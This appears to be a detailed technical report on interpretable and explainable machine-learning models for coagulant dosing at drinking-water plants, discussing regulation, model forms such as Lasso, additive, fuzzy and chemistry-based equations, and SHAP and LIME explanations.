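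The manual must also cover "all water quality conditions", a requirement that may be harder to meet with a machine-learning model. If the river's turbidity never exceeds 80 NTU in the training data, the utility still needs a procedure for turbidity of 150 NTU. A six-month demonstration period might be dry and not include a serious storm, so a reviewing authority could reasonably ask for a longer one.

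Under the board's general policy on new technology, a state may accept a recent development after thorough tests at comparable full-scale plants or a long enough run at a pilot plant. It may also accept a performance bond or similar arrangement that protects the owner if the equipment fails. None of these options requires an explanation of how the technology reaches its results.

The policy statement covers unattended operation and off-site control. A plant with an operator on every shift could let a model control its coagulant pump without approval under this statement, though other state rules might apply. Some states have made similar conditions binding. The Wisconsin Administrative Code requires manual override, daily visits, standby operators and an alarm for chemical feed outside the desired range. That alarm would sound for a bad dose from any controller, interpretable or not, if staff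 had chosen the range well.

### When would a dosing model fall under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places strict duties on high-risk systems, including AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of the water supply. The European Commission says such AI is high-risk because a failure could endanger lives and health and disrupt social and economic activity. It is debatable whether a coagulant model counts as a safety component.

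In May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a final version could differ. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the draft's three conditions for infrastructure: the supplier must intend the system as a safety component, it must be used for one of the listed types of infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same dosing model could therefore be high-risk in a large city and fall outside this category in a small town.

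A utility does not have to tell suppliers whether it is a critical entity. Its procurement documents may simply require compliance with the high-risk rules. Contracts for dosing systems could therefore include a written demand for transparency, although the surveys of utilities recorded no such case.

Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure by addressing risks of physical harm or property damage. Systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost do not qualify. The draft's example for water is an AI system used as a pressure sensor in pressure monitoring. A coagulant model looks like optimisation, because it does not protect pipes or pumps and a supplier can describe it as a way to save chemicals.

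There is also a case for including a dosing model, because coagulation is part of a plant's defence against microbes and the Act's definition, as adopted in 2024, extends to components whose failure endangers people's health and safety. In the draft's examples, an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but one that provides information without directly triggering changes is not. By analogy, a dosing model is more likely to count under closed-loop control than in advisory mode. The draft also excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines where safety systems keep working independently of it. The same exclusion could apply to a dosing model at a plant with separate turbidity alarms and automatic shutdown.

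An AI system that monitored the filtered water and stopped the plant when it detected danger would be much harder to exclude, because the draft's safety functions include detecting and preventing harm. If a utility added an AI monitor to guard against an opaque dosing model, the Act might therefore apply to the monitor but not to the model.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force. According to McCann FitzGerald, the postponement did not change the substance of the duties. High-risk systems already in use before the new date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. This could matter a good deal for water,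 since public bodies run many supplies. It is less clear whether retraining a model on each new year of data would count as a significant design change.

### What would the Act require of a high-risk dosing model?

Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that the organisation using it can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions that describe the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances in which it may create risks. Where applicable, the instructions must describe features that help to explain the output. The words "where applicable" seem to allow systems without such features.

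The Article therefore does not clearly require an interpretable model. Suppose a controller recommends 34 mg/L of alum. Its instructions state how far its recommendations were from the best dose in tests, and the ranges of turbidity, colour and temperature for which those results hold. The screen warns the operator when the river water is outside those ranges. The operator can then judge how much weight to give the recommendation without seeing the calculation. A supplier could argue that this is enough to interpret the output, but a regulator could argue that the operator also needs to know which measurements produced the dose. The Article gives no criterion for deciding between these readings.

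Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Understanding a dosing model's limitations would include knowing whether it accounts for alkalinity. An operator could learn this from the instructions or from training, even if they couldn't interpret the model itself.

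Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and suppliers must declare the accuracy in the instructions. For dosing, the usefulness of that figure depends heavily on what the supplier chooses to measure, because a small error against operators' past doses would be weak evidence that the recommended dose would clean the water. The Article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

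Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the part AI played in them. This right does not apply to the critical-infrastructure category, so a customer could not use it to demand an explanation of the coagulant dose. The remaining transparency duties protect the utility and its staff, who can act on what they learn.

### Advice from cybersecurity agencies

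Cybersecurity agencies give more detailed advice about AI in control systems. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Other US agencies and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom contributed. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment, such as SCADA systems and the controllers on dosing pumps. The document is guidance, so utilities are not legally required to follow it.

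CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest first asking whether an established technology would meet the need. A feed-forward equation might be enough for a plant on a slow-changing river. If a utility chooses AI, they recommend limiting its active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI acts directly on the controls, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. A water plant could require approval for any model-driven dose change of more than 5 mg/L within an hour.

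The agencies' position is more cautious than the Ten States policy, which allows a whole plant to run unattended once the authority approves. This is partly because the board was writing about automation in general, whereas the agencies are concerned mainly with machine learning and language models. They consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions in industrial settings. Their general concern about reliability applies directly to a small network that predicts an alum dose, although their warning about language models does not.

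The risks the agencies describe include model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because new data differ from its training data or because the process has changed. Switching from alum to an iron coagulant would be one such change. They recommend logging the model's inputs and outputs, setting safe operating limits and validating the model regularly. Utilities should also decide in advance how poor the model's performance must become before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Emergency procedures should include ways to bypass the AI system when it fails.

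The returning operator then needs to know how to run the plant. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and one US utility raised the same fear in the survey on AI adoption. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including what they can see, hear or feel. At a coagulation plant, regular jar tests would let staff check the AI's outputs and practice their manual skills.

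The agencies warn that when a model's decisions are hard to understand, errors are harder to diagnose and systems are harder to audit, so recovery from a fault can take longer. They add that regulators may require a robust audit trail, but they name no rule that requires one. A log of inputs and doses would show an auditor what happened, but not why the model responded as it did. The agencies therefore encourage utilities to ask for clear documentation of how AI systems reach decisions and, where possible, to explore interpretable models or explanation tools. They consider it an open question whether explanation tools are good enough for industrial control.

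## How is a dosing model built so that an operator can read it?

The interpretable models that the cybersecurity agencies encourage utilities to explore are readable because the developer restricts their form before training, for example to a weighted sum, a set of curves or a list of rules. Training then finds the version of that form that best fits the data. The form must be flexible enough to represent the chemistry, but too much flexibility may produce a formula that nobody on shift can use.

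### Weighted sums

The simplest dosing model multiplies each measurement by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results, as the Irish colour-and-turbidity equation does. Nilsson and Hallgren (2015), in *Quicker response to quality changes in incoming water with decision support*, built such an equation for the Görväln plant near Stockholm, which supplies 500,000 people from Lake Mälaren. The plant's engineers picked 33 periods of about a day each when treatment had gone well, together covering a representative range of raw water. The researchers started with eight measurements, dropped temperature, pH and turbidity because they added nothing significant, and kept ultraviolet absorbance, colour, conductivity and two chemical measures of organic matter. Over two years of records, the equation's doses typically differed from the operators' by 2.9 mg/L, on doses of around 50 mg/L.

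Even an equation this short needs careful reading, because four of the five inputs come from a single optical probe and largely reflect the same organic matter, so they rise and fall together. Colour hardly ever changes alone, so its coefficient is a poor guide to its separate effect. Nilsson and Hallgren used partial least squares, a method designed for overlapping inputs, which first condenses them into a few combined quantities (two in this case). Because the four inputs share a probe, dirt on it could distort all of them at once. The plant set limits on each input and on the dose, but the researchers acknowledge that a combination of readings can be unlike anything in the training data even when each reading is within its limits.

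A short equation makes omissions easy to find. Nilsson and Hallgren suspect that operators sometimes dosed more than the equation recommended because high flow made the plant's ultraviolet disinfection less effective, and cleaner water compensated for that. An operator can see at once that the equation doesn't account for this, because it doesn't include flow.

### Adding terms and removing them again

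In a weighted sum, ten more units of turbidity always add the same amount to the dose. A polynomial is more flexible because it also includes squares, higher powers and products of the inputs. A term for turbidity times pH, for instance, lets the effect of turbidity depend on pH. But the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable as the degree rises. Six inputs give 6 terms at degree 1, 27 at degree 2, 209 at degree 4 and 8,007 at degree 10.

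A method called the Lasso removes most of them. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + α Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the dose in record i, xᵢⱼ is the value of term j in that record, and n is the number of records. The first part measures how badly the model fits. The second part is a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and the developer sets its weight, α. The penalty grows by α for each unit a coefficient moves away from zero, even when the coefficient is small, so a term that improves the fit by less than this gets a coefficient of exactly zero and drops out. Ridge regression, a related method, penalises the squares of the coefficients instead. The square of a small number is tiny, so ridge regression shrinks weak terms but rarely removes them. A model with few remaining terms is called sparse.

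*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Coagulant Dosing in Drinking Water Treatment Plants*, the Korean study from November 2025, applied both methods to a plant that treats about 200,000 cubic metres a day. The data were 8,303 hourly records from 2020, and the inputs were five raw-water measurements and the previous day's average dose. The researchers trained the models on the first 75% of the records and tested them on the last 25%. Splitting by date is a stricter test than splitting at random, which would put neighbouring hours of the same storm in both sets. August, the month with the highest average turbidity, probably fell entirely in the training set.

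| Model | Possible terms | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6 | 0.896 | 8.64% |
| Polynomial, degree 4, no penalty | 209 | 0.958 | 6.68% |
| Polynomial, degree 10, Lasso | 8,007 | 0.951 | 7.02% |

R² is the share of the variation in dose that a model accounts for. These figures appear to cover the whole year, including the training records. The linear model's R² was 0.880 on the test records alone.

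Without a penalty, the polynomials predicted poorly above degree 4, and from degree 7 their average error on the test records was over 100%. The Lasso penalty prevented this. The unpenalized degree-4 polynomial was still slightly more accurate than the best Lasso model, but with the Lasso the researchers did not have to choose the degree carefully.

### Reading the Korean equation

The researchers published the coefficients of the linear model, so anyone can check how it works. Rounded, the equation is:

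dose = 0.380 + 0.828 × yesterday's dose + 0.00299 × temperature + 0.000945 × turbidity − 0.0258 × pH − 0.000419 × conductivity + 0.00221 × colour

The study gives the dose in an unusual unit, (mg/L)·h, in which the plant's hourly values ranged from about 0.5 to 4.1. If a storm raised turbidity from 5 to 84 NTU and nothing else changed, the recommended dose would rise by 79 × 0.000945, or about 0.075. That is 5% more coagulant at July's average dose of 1.5. A change of 0.09 in yesterday's dose would have the same effect.

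The monthly averages show the same pattern. The equation gives a dose of 2.25 for average August conditions and 0.81 for average January conditions, close to the plant's actual averages of 2.2 and 0.8. But yesterday's dose accounts for 1.24 of the 1.43 difference between the two months, so the equation gets August right mainly because operators were already dosing more the day before.

The five water measurements add almost nothing to the fit. The correlation between yesterday's dose and today's is 0.944, so a model that used only yesterday's dose would account for about 89% of the variation (0.944²), compared with 89.6% for all six inputs. The R² of 0.896 is therefore little evidence that the model has learned how coagulation works.

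Turbidity can still matter for coagulation even though its term explains little, because yesterday's dose already reflects how operators responded to yesterday's turbidity. The researchers give two reasons for the strong link between one day's dose and the next: aluminium compounds from earlier dosing persist in the plant for several hours, and staff typically adjust the dose once a day after a jar test. The second is more convincing, because several hours is short compared with a day.

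The difference would matter most under closed-loop control, where the model itself would have set the previous day's dose. If turbidity jumped to 84 NTU and stayed there, the dose would rise by 0.075 on the first day and by a further 0.062 on the second. The total increase would approach 0.43, but it would take four days to get just over halfway, and many storms would be over by then. In advisory mode, operators would presumably override the recommendation, and their higher dose would feed into the next day's prediction. The researchers report that the linear model's errors rose markedly above 30 NTU and below 10 °C.

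The coefficients also contradict part of the study's account. The researchers name turbidity and past dosing as the strongest influences and describe colour as only weakly correlated with the dose, but their correlation table gives 0.660 for colour and 0.573 for turbidity. Colour moves the prediction by 0.71 over the range recorded that year (1 to 321 degrees), while turbidity moves it by less than 0.1 over its full range. An advantage of publishing a readable model is that anyone with a calculator can find this discrepancy.

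A model can copy operators without using yesterday's dose. The Görväln equation uses only current water measurements and had an R² of 0.952 on its training data. The Görväln plant draws its water from a lake, and turbidity in the selected periods never exceeded 7.5, so its operators' dosing was easier to imitate.

### Can anyone read 8,007 terms?

The Korean researchers recommend the degree-10 Lasso model over the linear one, and argue that its coefficients let operators understand and adjust the dose. This is plausible if the Lasso kept only a few of the 8,007 terms, but the study does not report how many it kept or list them. A patient operator could probably follow a calculation with a dozen terms, but not one with several hundred.

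Even a dozen terms could be hard to interpret. One possible term is turbidity cubed times pH squared times temperature to the fifth power. Raising turbidity changes every term that contains it, so no single coefficient gives the effect of turbidity.

The published settings make this problem look worse. The researchers rescaled the inputs so that each had a standard deviation of 1, and set α to 1.0 in a common software package whose Lasso minimises the expression above. A term can then stay in the formula only if its covariance with the model's remaining error reaches α. The study's error figures imply that the doses had a standard deviation of about 0.54, so a term with a standard deviation of 1 cannot reach a covariance above 0.54. No input could stay as a plain term, not even yesterday's dose, and only powers and products that vary more widely could remain. The final formula therefore has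 no plain turbidity term for an operator to read, unless the researchers scaled something in a way they do not describe.

The researchers also write that the model's transparency enhances operator trust. They did not test this on any operators.

### One curve for each input

An additive model is a compromise between a straight line and a large polynomial. It has the form

dose = β₀ + f₁(turbidity) + f₂(colour) + f₃(temperature) + …

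where each f is a curve that training fits to the data. An operator can read each curve like a chart on the control-room wall. Suppose the base dose is 15 mg/L, the turbidity curve is at 8 mg/L for 50 NTU, and the colour curve is at 6 mg/L for 40 degrees. The dose is 15 + 8 + 6 = 29 mg/L. If the turbidity curve flattens out above 100 NTU, the operator can see that too and ask whether the chemistry or a lack of storm data is responsible. The curves, unlike a SHAP chart, are the calculation itself.

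In an additive model, inputs cannot modify each other's effects. The turbidity curve adds 8 mg/L to the dose at 50 NTU whether the water is at 2 °C or 20 °C. This may be tolerable in a model that predicts the dose directly, but it is a serious flaw in one that predicts the result of a dose. If settled turbidity is modelled as one curve for the dose plus other curves for the raw water, the dose predicted to give the clearest water is the same in every season and every storm.

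McKelvey, Abassi and colleagues, in *Data-driven modeling techniques for prediction of settled water turbidity*, give an example from a full-scale plant that uses ferric chloride. Their polynomial model is additive, because it includes powers of six inputs but no products of them. The coagulant dose appears only as a cube, so predicted turbidity either always falls or always rises as the dose increases, and the model cannot represent the point at which more coagulant starts to do harm. Their linear model omits the dose because the selection procedure did not choose it. Both models can forecast settled turbidity, but the linear one cannot help anyone choose a dose and the polynomial would be a poor guide. A developer could fix this by adding a product of dose and raw-water turbidity, or a two-input surface that operators can read as a coloured map, but more than a few such additions would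 remove the simplicity that made the model attractive.

### Rules in words

The if-then rules of a fuzzy model use overlapping categories, so water can be partly "low" and partly "high" in turbidity. This avoids a sudden jump in dose when a reading crosses a boundary.

Suppose a plant has four rules. The dose is 20 mg/L when turbidity and colour are both low, 30 when only turbidity is high, 40 when only colour is high, and 50 when both are high. Today's turbidity counts as 0.7 low and 0.3 high, and the colour as 0.4 low and 0.6 high. Multiplying the turbidity and colour values that match each rule gives the four rules weights of 0.28, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.18. The dose is the weighted average, 35 mg/L. The operator can see that the rule for clear but coloured water contributed the most.

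The words are useful only if they keep their ordinary meaning. If training can move the categories, "medium" and "high" may end up covering almost the same range. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026) prevented this in *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* by spacing the categories evenly and keeping them fixed. Their work concerns desalination, but the method would also apply to coagulation. Three inputs with three categories each gave 27 rules, and removing those that the data rarely activated left 15. The average error was 7.0%, compared with about 8.2% for a model that placed its categories automatically, so fixing the meaning of the words did not reduce accuracy in this case.

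However, each of the 15 rules ends in an equation with four coefficients, so the model contains 60 coefficients. Some have signs that would be hard to explain to an operator. The number of rules also multiplies with each new input. The Korean study's six inputs, with three categories each, would give 729 rules before pruning.

### Formulas found by search

All the forms so far fix the model's shape and fit only its numbers to the data, whereas symbolic regression searches for the shape too. Gene expression programming, one version of symbolic regression, starts with a set of random formulas built from the inputs, constants and operations such as addition, division and square roots. The program scores each formula by its error, keeps the better ones, and creates new formulas by altering them and swapping parts between them. After many rounds, it returns the best formula found.

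In *Modeling Jar Test Results Using Gene Expression*, Alsaeed, Alaji and Ibrahim (2022) used this method to predict the best alum dose from turbidity, pH, alkalinity and temperature. The target was the dose that worked best in jar tests rather than the one operators had chosen. The best formula had a correlation of 0.91 with the jar-test doses and a typical error of 1.8. The researchers ran separate experiments at the high turbidity that floods bring, in which they also tested starch as a coagulation aid. These produced another formula, with a correlation of 0.92 and an error of 5.1. A plant using both formulas would need a clear rule for switching between them, or the dose could jump during a storm.

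A short formula can still give unsafe doses outside the range of the data used to fit it. The search favours formulas that fit well, so it may choose one that divides by (pH − 6) because this works on data between pH 6.5 and 8. At pH 6.05, the same formula would multiply that part of the dose by 20. An operator or engineer who reads the formula can spot the danger before the river reaches that pH. Developers can also penalise long formulas during the search, much as the Lasso penalises coefficients.

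### Equations from coagulation chemistry

A developer can also start from what chemists know about coagulation and leave only a few constants for the data to settle. Daraei, Awad and colleagues, in *A model based on DOC data for determination of alum dosing*, did this for dissolved organic carbon in Australian waters. Alum removes organic carbon with diminishing returns, and some of the carbon stays in the water at any dose. They describe this as

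remaining carbon = a + b × e^(−alum/c)

where a is the carbon that alum cannot remove, b is the carbon it can, and c is the dose that removes 63% of b. Each constant has a physical meaning. Jar tests on 17 samples showed that c was roughly 5.8 × (organic carbon)^0.88, so a plant can estimate it from one measurement. The dose that removes a share P of the removable carbon is then −c × ln(1 − P).

Water from the Myponga River contained 9.5 mg/L of organic carbon, for which the general formula gives a c of 42.1 mg/L. Removing 90% of the removable carbon would then take 96.9 mg/L of alum, and removing 95% would take 126 mg/L, about 29 mg/L more. Fitting c to the river's own jar test gives 46.2 mg/L and a dose of about 106 mg/L for 90% removal, so the general formula is about 9% too low here. One reason for such errors is that the formula includes the amount of organic matter but not its type.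 IWA Publishing's *Coagulation and Flocculation in Water and Wastewater Treatment* explains that smaller molecules, such as fulvic acids, are generally harder to remove than larger humic acids.

van Leeuwen, Holmes and colleagues, in *Modelling the Application of Inorganic Coagulants and pH Control Reagents*, had earlier built similar equations on ultraviolet absorbance and colour, which are quick and cheap to measure. They added an equation for the acid or alkali that would keep the pH on target, which addresses the alkalinity problem directly. They also had to define how much alum is enough. They chose the point at which another 10 mg/L of alum removes only 0.15 mg/L of organic carbon, and they openly call this choice arbitrary. A plant manager who wants to save chemicals or remove more carbon can change that number. In a model trained on past doses, the same policy is buried in the coefficients.

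Operators have used equations of this kind. According to *Implementation of predictive alum dose control systems*, plants in Adelaide used a model based on ultraviolet absorbance, colour and turbidity to predict doses weekly and whenever the water changed, before engineers developed an online version. The University of South Australia's *WTC Coag coagulant dose prediction application* reports that the software has been used successfully at more than ten Australian plants, though the university licenses it and has an interest in promoting it. Van Leeuwen and colleagues advise checking the predictions at each site and adjusting the equations if necessary.

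### Should the dose ever fall as turbidity rises?

Developers can also build knowledge into a model by restricting the shape of its curves. A natural restriction for dosing is that the dose must never fall as turbidity rises. Without it, a fitted curve can bend the wrong way where data are scarce. Take this example, with turbidity written as T:

dose = 10 + 0.4T − 0.002T²

The dose is 30 mg/L at 100 NTU but only 25 mg/L at 150 NTU, because the slope, 0.4 − 0.004T, is negative above 100 NTU. If the plant had only a few records above that level, the downturn might mean nothing.

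In a weighted sum, the developer can prevent this by requiring the turbidity coefficient to be zero or more. In the quadratic example, the slope changes steadily with T, so the developer only needs to require a slope of zero or more at both ends of the permitted range, such as 0 and 150 NTU. For a free curve in an additive model, the developer can divide the range into short segments and allow only upward or level steps between them. Training then finds the best fit among the models that meet the condition.

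Conditions like these keep the fitting problem convex, so the software cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than its close neighbours but not the best overall. *Convex Hybrid Modeling* (Tang, 2026), a paper on process control in general, develops convex methods for related purposes, including one that keeps a learned model close to a trusted reference model. At a water plant, the reference could be the existing dose table, and a penalty would grow as the model's recommendations moved away from it. An operator would then need to study only the places where the two differ.

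The turbidity condition can be wrong if the model lacks an important input, such as organic carbon, because the condition applies only when everything else stays the same. One sample that Daraei and colleagues tested had a turbidity of only 5.4 NTU but 19.5 mg/L of organic carbon, while another had a turbidity of 118 NTU but 4.9 mg/L of organic carbon. The published constants imply that the first needed about 200 mg/L of alum for efficient carbon removal and the second about 55 mg/L. A model with turbidity as its only input could not fit both samples if its dose were never allowed to fall as turbidity rose.

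Very clear water is another exception. It has so few particles that they seldom collide, so a plant may have to rely on sweep flocculation. With somewhat more particles, charge neutralisation may work at a lower dose. Under Idaho's rule and Oregon's state guidance, a plant should never shut off its primary coagulant, so a developer should set a minimum dose as well as restricting the slope.

The condition that the dose never fall as turbidity rises can also be harmful when alkalinity is low. If a storm has diluted the river's alkalinity, more alum may push the pH out of the range in which floc forms. The plant may need to hold the alum dose steady, or reduce it, while it adds lime. A model under this condition cannot recommend a reduction for that reason unless alkalinity or pH is among its inputs. It is safer to apply the condition only over the range of water quality in which the plant's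 own jar tests support it.

### A readable copy or a testable forecast

Huang and colleagues, who built the Taiwanese jar-test system, object to training a model on operators' decisions, so they would object to the Korean model no matter how few terms it had. Their model instead predicts the settled-water quality that a given dose will produce.

Huang and colleagues' coagulation reaction model relies on a trained machine-learning model, so despite its name, an operator may not be able to read it. The operator can still test its predictions. If the system predicts that 28 mg/L will bring settled turbidity to 1.2 NTU, a jar test gives a quick check and the plant's turbidity meter gives a better one a few hours later. With the Korean equation, an operator can follow every step but still not know whether the dose will work. The researchers recognise this gap and suggest that future versions include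 settled turbidity, filtered turbidity and leftover aluminium.

Huang and colleagues write that existing empirical models reduce coagulant use by 10% at most, compared with 33.7% in their on-site evaluations. The figures come from different plants, so they do not show that one kind of model is better. A developer can combine a readable form with a better target, as Alsaeed and colleagues did by fitting a formula to jar tests.

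### How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

Models' accuracy can be fairly compared only on the same data, because some rivers are much easier to predict than others. On the Korean data, increasing the number of terms from 6 to 209 reduced the average error from 8.64% to 6.68%. The researchers claim accuracy comparable to that of opaque models, but they did not run a neural network or tree ensemble on the same records. Alsaeed and colleagues report that linear regression gave poor results on the jar tests for which their search found a good formula, so in that case a more flexible but still readable model recovered much of the accuracy that linear regression lost.

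McKelvey and colleagues compared readable and opaque models on the same 2,527 daily records from 2011 to 2019. On a scale from 0 to 1, the test error was 0.176 for the linear model, 0.171 for the additive polynomial and 0.124 for a neural network. Settled turbidity in these records ranged from 0.163 to 0.650 NTU, so the errors correspond to roughly 0.086, 0.083 and 0.060 NTU. The network's advantage over the polynomial was about 0.02 NTU, which would hardly matter to an operator trying to keep settled water below 2 NTU.

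Even that advantage may be exaggerated. The researchers chose the size of the network partly by its error on the test data, and they split the days at random, so the network could benefit from training on the days just before and after a test day. They also removed readings more than two standard deviations from the average, which left no raw water above 12 NTU, so the comparison cannot show which model would do better in a storm.

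The same study tested a method that predicts settled turbidity by averaging the turbidity on the 35 most similar days in the record. Its test error, 0.154, was between those of the polynomial and the network. The method has no equation to read, but an operator could look up the 35 days in the plant's log and judge whether they resemble today.

Alansari's thesis reports a much larger gap between models tested on a water absent from the training data. The regression models predicted turbidity removal with errors of 28 to 37%, while a deep neural network had an error of 9.6%. The regression models ranged from simple linear models to Gaussian process regression, which is flexible but hard to read, so opacity alone did not produce good results. Given four measurements of the raw water, the network could also map the conditions in which coagulation would work, which would otherwise take 17 jar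 tests. An operator could not follow how the network produced the map, but could check parts of it with a few jars.

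## What can explanations added to an opaque model tell an operator?

When a dosing model is opaque, developers often add a post-hoc explanation, usually SHAP. Such a method runs the finished model many times and summarises how the model's output responds to its inputs. Al-Rashed found that studies of membrane bioreactors, a type of wastewater plant, used SHAP far more than any other method, and coagulation researchers use it too. A SHAP chart has one bar for each measurement, and the length of each bar depends on choices that rarely appear on the chart.

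### How SHAP divides up a dose

SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it by treating a model's inputs as the team and its prediction as the winnings.

A hypothetical model uses only turbidity and pH. Its average recommendation over the plant's records, the baseline, is 20 mg/L. Today it recommends 30 mg/L, which leaves a difference of 10 mg/L to explain. Someone who knew only today's turbidity would expect the model to recommend 26 mg/L, and someone who knew only the pH would expect 22 mg/L.

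Turbidity alone therefore adds 6 mg/L and pH alone adds 2 mg/L. The remaining 2 mg/L appears only when both are known. SHAP divides this remainder between them by revealing the inputs in every possible order and averaging what each one adds across those orders.

| Order | Turbidity adds | pH adds |
|---|---|---|
| Turbidity first | 26 − 20 = 6 | 30 − 26 = 4 |
| pH first | 30 − 22 = 8 | 22 − 20 = 2 |
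| Average | 7 | 3 |

Turbidity gets credit for 7 mg/L and pH for 3, and together they account for the whole 10. For any number of inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for input i, n is the number of inputs, and S is a group of inputs revealed before i. The term v(S) is the expected dose when only the inputs in S are known. The sum covers every group that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before i. With two inputs, both fractions are one half. Seven inputs have 128 possible groups and 5,040 orders, so software often estimates the credit from a sample.

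Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only formula for which the credits add up to the prediction, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes in a way that makes the input count for more. But there is more than one way to calculate the v(S) values that the formula needs.

### Leaving an input out

Most models cannot run with a measurement missing, so to find the 26 in the example, the software keeps today's turbidity, takes pH readings from perhaps a hundred past records, runs the model on each combination and averages the doses. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average dose over water that matches today's in the known inputs. They also offer a shortcut that treats the inputs as independent, so the pH readings can come from any day, whatever the turbidity was.

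With the shortcut, each input's credit in a weighted sum is its coefficient times the difference between today's reading and its average reading. In the earlier example of the Irish equation and a dirty colour meter, colour would get credit for the whole 5 mg/L jump if its average reading were 40 degrees. SHAP can give a similar clue about a neural network, so an operator can still have some idea which instrument to check when the model is opaque.

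A positive SHAP value means that the input's current reading raised the prediction relative to the baseline, but the sign is easy to misread. Nasir and Li (2024) mistakenly write that a positive value means that raising the input typically raises the prediction, in a wastewater study titled *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. If a model recommends more coagulant when the pH is low, a low pH reading has a positive SHAP value, but raising the pH would reduce the recommended dose.

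### One recommendation or the whole year?

The credits of 7 and 3 explain one recommendation. Researchers more often publish a ranking of the inputs, based on the average size of each input's credit across all records, ignoring sign. An operator on shift needs the explanation of the current recommendation. Turbidity might average only 2 mg/L of credit over a year, compared with 6 mg/L for colour, yet account for 12 mg/L on the night of a storm. A ranking is more useful to the engineer who decides whether to install the model, because it can show that the model depends on an unexpected input.

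An importance ranking covers only the inputs that the developer included. *Modeled Groundwater Decline is Associated with Lower Arsenic Concentrations in Hanoi* warns that a high rank does not make an input more important than relevant ones outside the model, such as pH. A ranking from a dosing model without alkalinity would not show that alkalinity mattered.

*Modeling Coagulant Dosage in Water Treatment Plant*, the Algerian study by Fouchal, Merabet and colleagues, is a typical example of a published ranking of a model's inputs. It used 1,345 daily samples from February 2018 to August 2023, covering about two thirds of the days in that period. Nine deep-learning models predicted the dose of aluminium sulphate from temperature, pH, conductance, turbidity, dissolved oxygen, ultraviolet absorbance and colour. The best model combined a network that retains information from earlier days with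 one that detects short patterns, and its average error was 1.82 mg/L. SHAP mostly ranked conductance and colour as the strongest influences on the predicted dose.

Colour makes chemical sense as a sign of organic matter. Conductance, which measures dissolved salts, is harder to interpret. Gonzales Medina, Carlos Mendoza and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Forest Model for Optimizing Coagulant Doses in Drinking Water Treatment* that conductance at a Peruvian plant rose and fell closely with alkalinity and hardness. Alkalinity is not among the seven Algerian inputs, so conductance may be partly standing in for it. An operator who read the ranking as a chemical explanation might think that dissolved salt determines the dose.

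When Fouchal and colleagues added the day, month and year as inputs, the best model's average error fell to 1.21 mg/L. The month may capture seasonal changes that the instruments miss, but it may also capture the staff's seasonal habits. If a chart attributes 4 mg/L to the month, the operator has nothing to measure or test. The year is an even stranger input because every future year lies outside the training data.

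### Limits an operator could read

In *Knowledge embedding and interpretable machine learning optimize comprehensive benefits for water treatment*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) combined explanation with limits on what the model could recommend. They compared eight methods for controlling coagulation and chose a random forest, which had an error of 2.53%. They used the model's settings to impose thresholds for water quality, energy use and cost. They report that the constrained forest can reduce turbidity by 16.36% and dosing cost by 9.64%.

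The 2.53% error measures how well the forest's predictions fitted data. The two improvements, according to the study's abstract, come from a combination of real experiments and extrapolation by simulation. The abstract does not separate the contributions of experiment and simulation to either figure, so neither figure is good evidence of what a running plant would save.

Wang and colleagues also write that their interpretability analysis shows the model can accurately identify how much coagulant the water needs. Only results from treated water, in a jar or in the plant, can show this, because the analysis describes just how the model uses its inputs. The upper limits on turbidity and cost may be more useful to an operator than the analysis, since a person can read and question them without following several hundred decision trees.

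### A simple stand-in for the model

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of today's readings, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a weighted sum of the readings to the resulting doses. The fit gives the most weight to copies close to today's readings, and a penalty keeps the sum simple. For water like today's, the sum might add 0.1 mg/L to the dose for each extra NTU of turbidity and 0.2 mg/L for each extra degree of colour.

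LIME and SHAP can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model raises the dose with turbidity up to 100 NTU and then holds it level. At 150 NTU, SHAP assigns turbidity a large value because the dose is far above average, while LIME assigns it almost none because a few more NTU would not change the dose. The operator needs to know whether a chart shows why the dose differs from average or how it would respond to small changes in the inputs.

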